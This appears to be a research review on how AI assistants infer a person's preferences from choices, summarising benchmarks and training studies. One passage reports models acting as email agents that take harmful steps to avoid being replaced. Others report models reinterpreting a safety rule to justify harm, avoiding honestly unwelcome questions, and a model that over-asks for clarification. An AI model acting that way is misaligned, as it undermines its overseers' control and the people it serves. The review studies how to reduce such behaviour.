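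The data can sometimes reveal such a change. The train example has four equations but only three independent unknowns, which leaves one prediction to test. If the principal stays at home on 98 percent of the days that begin there, a fixed reward implies that they also stay at the office on 82 percent of the days that begin at the office, up from 50. Being at the office is now more valuable because it is hard to get back there from home. If the principal still leaves the office half the time, no fixed reward fits both periods. The assistant can also wait until the trains are reliable again and see whether the old behavior returns.

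If preferences could change freely, each task could have its own reward, and behavior in the second task would give no information about the reward in the first. For rewards that vary over time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes favoring explanations with few changes, or with a small set of features that all the rewards share. An assistant could likewise assume that tastes stay the same until there is good evidence of a change.

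The principal also has to understand the new task. A principal with the deposit reward who hasn't heard about the trains would keep setting out half the time, and the assistant would conclude that the reward is zero. A partial misunderstanding is almost as bad. If the principal thinks that 95 percent of trips succeed when only half do, they will set out on 44 percent of days. An assistant that assumes the principal knows the true rate will infer a deposit of 0.8 instead of 10. The principal's choices at the office will fit this wrong answer perfectly, so the test for a fixed reward won't detect the error. The assistant should explain the change, ask the principal what they expect to happen, and perhaps ignore the first few days while the principal gets used to it.

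Finally, the change itself must not act as advice. If the assistant puts 3 p.m. at the top of the list, the principal may take it as a recommendation, just as they might if the assistant had drafted it. The assistant should therefore explain that the order is random, or use changes it didn't cause, such as a train strike or the end of a course. Outside events can also carry information, since a strike may suggest that the roads will be busy. And a principal who tries an afternoon meeting for the first time may discover that they like it. That is good for the principal, but their later choices no longer show what they wanted before the experiment.

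### Tasks that are too costly or dangerous

Some informative tasks aren't worth the inconvenience. Sending the principal on a ten-minute detour is reasonable if the answer will affect two hundred bookings a year, but not if it will affect one. When changing the task is harder than observing choices, the assistant can observe more choices after each change. Villin and colleagues find that, up to a limit, collecting several demonstrations in each environment reduces the error about as much as spreading the same number over more rounds.

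An assistant should not make its principal miss a client's deadline to find out how much they mind. Excluding such tasks leaves some preferences that the assistant can't learn, however much data it collects from the permitted ones. Villin and colleagues prove that the possible loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the learner collects demonstrations, while the other stays the same and depends on how much the best behavior in the new environment relies on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) illustrates the same limitation with a learner that can't infer how bad lava is because there is none in its training environment.

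The gap matters only for some decisions. Suppose missing the deadline would be as bad for the principal as *m* minutes of extra travel, and the assistant knows only that *m* is between 0 and 1,000. A schedule that saves an hour at a 5 percent risk of missing the deadline is worth it for every possible *m*, since the expected loss is at most 50 minutes. A schedule that saves 20 minutes at the same risk is worth it only if *m* is below 400. The assistant can go ahead with the first schedule, but for the second it should ask or take the safe option.

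Small risks that the principal already takes can narrow the range. If the principal knowingly accepts a 1 percent risk of missing a deadline to save three minutes, *m* is at most 300, and the 20-minute saving is worth the risk too. Observing such choices is safer than creating them, because if the assistant set up fifty and the principal took the risk every time, the chance of missing at least one deadline would be 39 percent.

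People can also react to a danger before it happens. In one set of grids that Larian and colleagues used, the learner gained more information from emergency stops than from comparisons when the feedback was picked at random. The simulated teacher tended to stop the learner just before it entered lava, whereas two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Buening and colleagues describe a method by He and Dragan that looks for unusual environments where a provisional reward fails, so that a person can revise it. An assistant could similarly show its principal a risky schedule without booking it. The principal would be reacting to a hypothetical case, so the reaction's value as evidence would depend on whether they can judge how they would feel if the deadline really passed.

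## What language models infer from ambiguous demonstrations

An assistant often has to act before it can try an informative task, or when no such task would be worth trying. If its evidence fits several preferences equally well, its decision depends on its prior, the probability it assigned to each preference before seeing any evidence.

Suppose all two hundred of the principal's morning meetings were also video calls. The principal may like mornings or may like video calls, and the bookings don't change the odds the assistant started with. A client now offers a choice between 9 a.m. in person and 3 p.m. by video. The assistant will pick the morning if it started with odds of 3 to 1 that the preference is for mornings, and the video call if it started with odds of 1 to 3.

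The designer of a small statistical model writes down its prior, but a language model's prior comes from its training and can't be looked up. Researchers can still learn about it by giving the model ambiguous examples and checking how it generalizes from them.

### Values and surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind. Each question describes a fictional user who has repeatedly chosen between two AI agents. In one set of examples, the user needs help with legal work and always chooses an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback. The rejected agent always corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. The user may care about avoiding harm, or may just like frequent feedback.

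The test question then swaps the feedback styles. One agent avoids harm but rarely gives feedback, and the other corrects past errors and gives feedback often. The model predicts which agent the user would choose. Its score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the agent whose value the user favored before.

The benchmark uses 11 values, drawn from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. It combines them with 20 pairs of surface features that crowdworkers rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. Ashkinaze and colleagues sampled 400 combinations of values, features and settings, and showed the models 5, 20 or 40 examples before each test question. Each of nine models was given 12,000 questions.

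The models made the value-based prediction only 30 percent of the time, ranging from 23 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models scored slightly lower than smaller ones overall. The number of examples made almost no difference, as Bayes' rule implies when every example fits both explanations equally well.

OpenAI, Google and Meta released the nine models in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models seem to have no published scores, so the 30 percent figure may not apply to them.

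### What the score measures

A model can score low without making mistakes, since the examples support both predictions equally. Suppose 40 percent of real users with such a record care mainly about the value and 60 percent about the surface feature. A model that always made the more likely prediction would score zero on the benchmark, even though no other strategy could be right more often. If the percentages were reversed, the best strategy would score 100 percent. Nobody has measured what such users do, so we don't know which score to aim for. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based prediction isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than raw scores.

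The benchmark's human participants checked the materials but did not take the main test. In one check, they learned which value a user preferred and then predicted the user's choice between two agents. They picked the agent with that value in 91 percent of 200 trials. In another, they read descriptions of two combinations of values and features and correctly matched them to the agents in 98 percent of 210 trials. These results show that the texts express the intended values and features, but they do not show how people would resolve the ambiguity.

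Ashkinaze and colleagues tried two other prompts on a smaller set of questions. One told the models to follow the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Prompt | All nine models | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 30% | 24% | 40% |
| Follow the underlying values | 33% | 30% | 44% |
| Reason step by step | 25% | 19% | 37% |

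The instruction to follow values makes one answer correct, and the models usually missed it. When a prompt named the value that the user preferred, they picked the matching agent 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than people did. The models could therefore apply a value but had difficulty inferring it from examples. That difficulty alone should have left them guessing, with scores near 50 percent, but they scored lower. The surface features apparently kept influencing their predictions even after the instruction to disregard them. Step-by-step reasoning may have made this worse, because the models' written explanations often mentioned the surface features.

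The score therefore probably depends on how easily a model detects each pattern in the text and how plausible it rates each explanation. The result might be very different if every example named the value.

The models generalized some values more often than others. When the user had favored tradition, they made the value-based prediction 51 percent of the time. They were more likely to generalize values they rated as distinctive and less likely to generalize values they rated as widely held. This is surprising if the prior is a guess about what most people want, but the analysis was exploratory and shows only a correlation.

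Any two models also gave the same answer to 74 percent of questions on average. If each had independently picked the value-based answer 30 percent of the time, they would have agreed on about 58 percent. A company that asked a second model to check the first one's reading of a customer would therefore get less independent evidence than it might expect.

The benchmark also allowed only a choice between two options. An assistant in the same position could ask the user whether feedback or avoiding harm matters more, which would often be better than either prediction.

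### Supplying the reasons first

If the prior decides between explanations, changing the prior should change what a model learns from the same demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this by training on chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant that likes affordable things might express these preferences, but so might one that likes American things, or one that just has these tastes in cheese.

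Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on different sets of synthetic documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by a commitment to affordability, and the other by pro-American values. The researchers then trained both copies on the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

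Both copies received the same cheese chats, so the chats could not have caused the difference between the two copies. But the chats did have an effect, since models that had read the documents and then received general training without the chats generalized less strongly. A calculation shows how the chats can strengthen generalization. Suppose that an assistant with neither value would express these cheese preferences one time in ten, and that after reading the affordability documents, a model has the following prior.

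| Explanation | Before the cheese chats | Fit to the chats | After the cheese chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values affordability | 30% | 1 | 76% |
| Values American things | 3% | 1 | 8% |
| Neither | 67% | 0.1 | 17% |

The chats count against the last explanation, which makes affordability much more likely, but they leave the odds of affordability over American values at 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, and training a neural network isn't literally an application of Bayes' rule, but the results fit this pattern.

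The same method changed behavior in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues wrote documents about how a model should regard its own replacement, trained models on them, and then trained the models on simple one-turn conversations. They tested the resulting models as email agents that discover a plan to replace them and have a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. The rate of harmful behavior fell from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on conversations alone, with written reasoning included, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. With much more of this conversation training, the second model's rate also came close to zero without the documents.

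Written rules can be ambiguous in the same way as demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that models trained on a bare list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20 percent of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons behind the original rules reduced it to 2 percent.

### The follow-up on Gemini

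Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, to test whether documents about Gemini's good traits, and chats that demonstrated them, would improve behavior in unfamiliar situations. The chats improved results on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the chats, but the team spent many weeks getting them to work at all. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team did not repeat the experiment with two rival values, so the cheese result still comes from only one small model.

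The team also produced ambiguous demonstrations by accident. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, it wrote examples in which the model did so. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Every example contained an unclear question, so the examples fit "always ask" as well as "ask when the question is unclear". Examples of clear questions with direct answers would have counted against "always ask".

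Such patterns can be hard to notice because each example looks reasonable on its own, so the team had a language model search batches of examples for patterns that occurred too often. Removing the examples that opened with emotional validation reduced such openings in the trained model from 26 to 20 percent, but had little effect on the safety test the team had expected it to improve. A model can therefore pick up a habit from its demonstrations without any change in the scores its developers track.

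### Which values a model connects

Even without special documents, a model already connects values in ways that aren't easy to predict. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four models, each copy on one of 49 values. They then measured how strongly each copy followed 66 values in situations where two values conflicted.

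The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training a model on one value moved it toward the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The similarity between the models' internal activations while they applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but this is still far below the maximum of about 0.89 for any such symmetric measure. The pattern of internal similarities was much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84.

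These experiments changed the models' own values and did not have them infer anyone else's. If similar connections affect what a model infers about people, an assistant that learns one fact about its principal may also draw conclusions that nobody would guess from the wording of that fact, and another assistant might well draw the same ones.

### Identifying a value or choosing one

The cheese chats didn't identify the value behind them. The documents about affordability settled the ambiguity by adding an assumption. The method also worked with a different assumption, so its success is no evidence that the affordability assumption is true.

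This is not a problem for a developer choosing a model's values. The developer knows which generalization it wants, and there is no earlier fact about the model's values that it could get wrong. By writing the documents, the developer chooses a value and explains the choice.

An assistant learning about its principal is in a different position, because the principal already has preferences. If the assistant's developer trains it on articles explaining that people who book mornings think best early in the day, it will interpret morning bookings that way, even if the principal books mornings to be free when school ends. The assistant may be very confident in this interpretation, but its confidence will come from the developer's choice of articles.

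A reason helps identify the value if the principal who gives it is sincere and knows their own mind, because the reason then depends on what is true of the principal, unlike the developer's articles. The assistant can also test the reason, here by checking whether the bookings change during the school holidays.

In the cheese example, a choice between a cheap French cheese and an expensive American one would separate the two values, just as suitable changes of task separated preferences in the previous section. Li and colleagues deliberately left out such comparisons to show the effect of the documents. Someone who wanted to know what a real person valued should include them, because the choices themselves would then favor one explanation and the documents would matter less.

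### How much a default already predicts

When an assistant predicts its principal's choices well, some of its success may come from predictions it would have made for anyone. The lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, lets us measure this. Each of 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted that person's choices in 13 new pairs. Different versions of the agent received different information.

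| What the agent knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent with no personal information was right 65 percent of the time, or on about 8.5 of the 13 questions. Knowing all the person's earlier choices raised its accuracy to 74 percent, or about 1.2 more correct predictions. Most of the agent's advantage over coin-tossing came from its default, so the 74 percent alone might have led us to overestimate how well it knew these people.

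This is partly because two of the 13 questions were easy, for example because one lottery was at least as good as the other in every respect. The agent with all the choices got 99 percent of these right. If the agent with no information also got both right, which seems likely, it was right on only about 59 percent of the other 11, compared with about 70 percent for the agent with all the choices.

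Easy questions were also less useful as evidence, because most people answer them the same way and the answers show little about any one person. Two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions when the questions were hard or often lead people to violate expected utility theory, but not when they were easy.

The agent probably couldn't have learned much more from these choices. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to each person's 13 choices, and it predicted 75 percent of the new ones, not significantly better than the agent. A model with one number for attitude to risk could therefore replace whatever prior the language model used. Economists have long known what to measure in choices between lotteries, but other kinds of preferences may not have such a convenient model.

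The disadvantage of written instructions almost disappeared when Claude wrote them from the person's choices, so the main problem was how people worded their own instructions. The more often people violated expected utility theory, the more trouble they had, perhaps because their preferences take more words to describe.

People were also poor judges of how well the agents understood them. Each person chose whether to rely on the agent given their choices or the one given their instructions. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the agent that did better for them, which is not significantly different from chance. A principal's belief that an assistant understands them may therefore be weak evidence that it does.

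Finally, models differ in how they weigh conflicting evidence. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instructions, and examined cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects the companies' training methods. Two assistants with the same information could therefore treat a principal differently when the principal says one thing and does another.

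### Estimating a model's own preferences

Researchers can try to infer an assistant's preferences from its default behavior. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave patient descriptions to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and let each model diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated how heavily each model seemed to penalize a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

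To do this, they needed to know what the model believed about the patient. If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing it risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and ruling it out risks missing an illness with probability p. A model that minimizes expected cost will prefer diagnosing to ruling out only if

cost of a missed illness / cost of a false alarm ≥ (1 − p)/p.

A diagnosis at p = 0.2 implies that a missed illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm, while one at p = 0.5 implies only that it is at least as bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for its probability, and checked that moderate errors in the reported probabilities hardly changed the estimates.

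The models deferred almost every time in some settings. Such a strong default reveals little about the penalties for a missed illness and a false alarm. If a model always defers, the penalty for deferring must be small compared with the expected penalty for either diagnosis, but a missed illness could still be twice or fifty times as bad as a false alarm. To find out, an observer would need to remove the option to defer or increase its penalty.

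The default also depended on the prompt. When the prompt stated a probability of illness, the models became more decisive, as if they were more averse to deferring. This happened even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate. The stated probability should have affected only the models' beliefs, but it also changed the preferences implied by their choices.

This matters for an assistant that compares its principal's behavior with its own default, as in the section on reference policies. If it measures the default with one wording and makes decisions with another, it may attribute the effect of the wording to the principal. Ellis and Huang's comparison suggests that it is better to keep the task the same and remove only the personal information.

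Asking a model about its default isn't a good substitute for observing its choices. The costs that Yamin and colleagues estimated from behavior accounted for 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the costs that the models reported for the task in general accounted for only 24 to 58 percent. Telling the models to use particular costs usually moved their choices in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and sometimes in the wrong direction. An assistant may therefore fail to follow a preference even after the principal has stated it exactly.

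*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of choices by letting 20 models from ten companies choose between tasks and then making them start on the task they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. When choosing questions to answer, nearly all the models most often picked ones designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when free to write anything. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, so the influence of an assistant's own preferences may become easier to detect but harder to overcome.

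The models' preferences were also similar. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of questions and around 0.5 to 0.6 for occupational tasks. A principal who switches assistants may therefore find that the new one has much the same default. If both suggest mornings and the principal accepts both times, the second acceptance adds little evidence about what the principal wants.

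When choosing which questions to answer, the models Wang and colleagues studied strongly avoided those to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given the size of the effect, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven, although the models disagreed somewhat about which questions belonged in this group. The study didn't test which questions models ask a principal. But if the same tendency affects what assistants ask, they may avoid asking whether a principal's habit of booking mornings is a mistake, even when the answer would tell them more than another year of bookings.
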